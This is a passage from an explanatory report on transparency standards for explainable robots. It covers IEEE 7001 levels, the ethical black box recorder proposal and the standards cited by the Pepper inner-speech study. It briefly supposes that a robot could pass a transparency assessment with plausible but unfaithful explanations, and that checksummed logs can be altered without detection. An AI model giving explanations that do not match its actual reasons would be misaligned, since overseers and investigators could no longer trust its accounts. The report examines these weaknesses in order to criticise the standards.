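The machinery rules also apply in Northern Ireland under its post-Brexit trading arrangements. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms that the July 2026 changes to the Machinery Regulation apply there too, but the rest of the Digital Omnibus does not.

Britain's engineering research council published a much older statement of principle. Under it, as Winfield and colleagues recount, robots shouldn't deceive vulnerable users and their "machine nature should be transparent". A robot can satisfy this by making it obvious that it is a robot, without explaining anything it does.

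### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The engineers' association IEEE has a voluntary standard that is much more specific about explanations. IEEE ratified the draft, P7001, as IEEE 7001-2021, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The draft names five audiences: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It scores a robot's transparency from 0 to 5 for each audience. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of the levels for two of them.

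| Level | What users get | What accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different situations | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timestamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes major decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
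| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

Level 3 for users would require the kitchen robot to have a function that explains its last action in speech or on a screen. If its owner asked why it had gone to the dishwasher, it might display, "The door was shut and I couldn't open it with my hands full." Level 3 covers what the robot has already done, which section 1.1.6(g) does not. Level 4 covers questions such as what happens if the robot drops something, the kind that people rated most important in Wachowiak and colleagues' study.

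The draft comes closer than the Machinery Regulation to requiring a true reason, because its definition of transparency rules out false or deceptive information. But an assessor only has to check whether the robot has the function. The kitchen robot that had only copied people could pass by giving the same sensible answer, unless the assessor also tried it with the dishwasher already open. The drafters were aware of part of this problem, and some questioned whether a robot should interpret its own behaviour at all, since the interpretation could add errors that a plain log wouldn't contain.

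A robot can comply with the draft by reaching level 1 for a single audience, so a user manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues therefore say it would be misleading to call a robot compliant without giving its level for each audience. The levels for users aren't cumulative, so a robot could answer "why" questions without having a manual.

A higher level of transparency isn't always better. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional company that designs a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and leaves out spoken or written answers, because the machine does only a few things and can signal them with lights and sounds. For investigators it chooses level 3, without logged reasons, because the machine doesn't learn. These choices sensibly avoid unwanted narration, but an investigator might still want to know why a simple machine had blocked a fire exit.

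### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a version for robots with an "ethical governor", a component that handles their ethical reasoning. The box would store the governor's internal states from just before an accident, so that an investigator could find out exactly why the robot made a bad decision. Finding the exact reason is realistic if the governor applies readable rules, but much less so if a neural network makes the decision.

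Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the proposal into a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Their box receives sensor readings, motor commands and decisions from the robot, "ideally with the reasons". Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the box is full, it overwrites its oldest record. At one record per second, a box with room for 400 records would keep less than seven minutes of history, and a full year would take about 31.5 million records.

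In this draft, the reasons, sensor readings and motor commands are all optional. A valid record needs little more than the time and some bookkeeping data. The only protection for each record is a simple checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who altered a record on purpose could calculate a new checksum to match.

The box would be more useful if a manufacturer filled in the optional fields. One field holds the robot's decision and the reason for it, and another holds its text replies to the user. An investigator could compare the two to see whether the robot gave its user the same reason it logged. A mismatch would show that at least one of them was wrong or incomplete, but a match wouldn't prove that the reason was faithful, because the same program might have written both after the fact.

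Winfield and colleagues also suggest using the box to answer users' "Why did you just do that?" questions. They acknowledge in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule, since the robot would have to read its own recorder. Giving the robot a second copy of the log to consult would solve this by keeping the investigators' copy passive. The user's explanation could also leave out most of the data.

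### What the Pepper study took from its "standards"

Pipitone and Chella reported that Pepper met the requirements of two "international standards" better when it thought aloud. The two were ISO/TS 15066 and a 2017 report on robot ethics by COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology. Neither is a standard for robots that explain themselves.

ISO/TS 15066 is a technical specification for the physical safety of industrial robots that share a workspace with people, including how fast a robot may move near a worker and how hard it may press against one. Pipitone and Chella considered Pepper safe because its arms couldn't reach the participant. They also cite the specification as the source of two timing requirements, under which the robot must always decide within a "threshold time" whether to act. But the study doesn't set a threshold, so it can't show whether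 Pepper met these requirements. It did find that inner speech made the timing worse, delaying Pepper's actions by nearly a minute on average.

The COMEST report is advice to lawmakers and engineers. Genethique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics* describes it as an ethical framework that could inform anything from engineers' codes of conduct to national laws and international conventions. Alliance VITA, a French advocacy group, asks in an article on the report who should be responsible for what robots do as they become more autonomous.

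Pipitone and Chella cite the report for a requirement that the robot's "decision path must be traceable and reproducible", but they measured this only by their one participant's impression. Someone trying to establish responsibility months later would need a record. Pepper's program could have kept one by logging the rules that fired and the facts they used.
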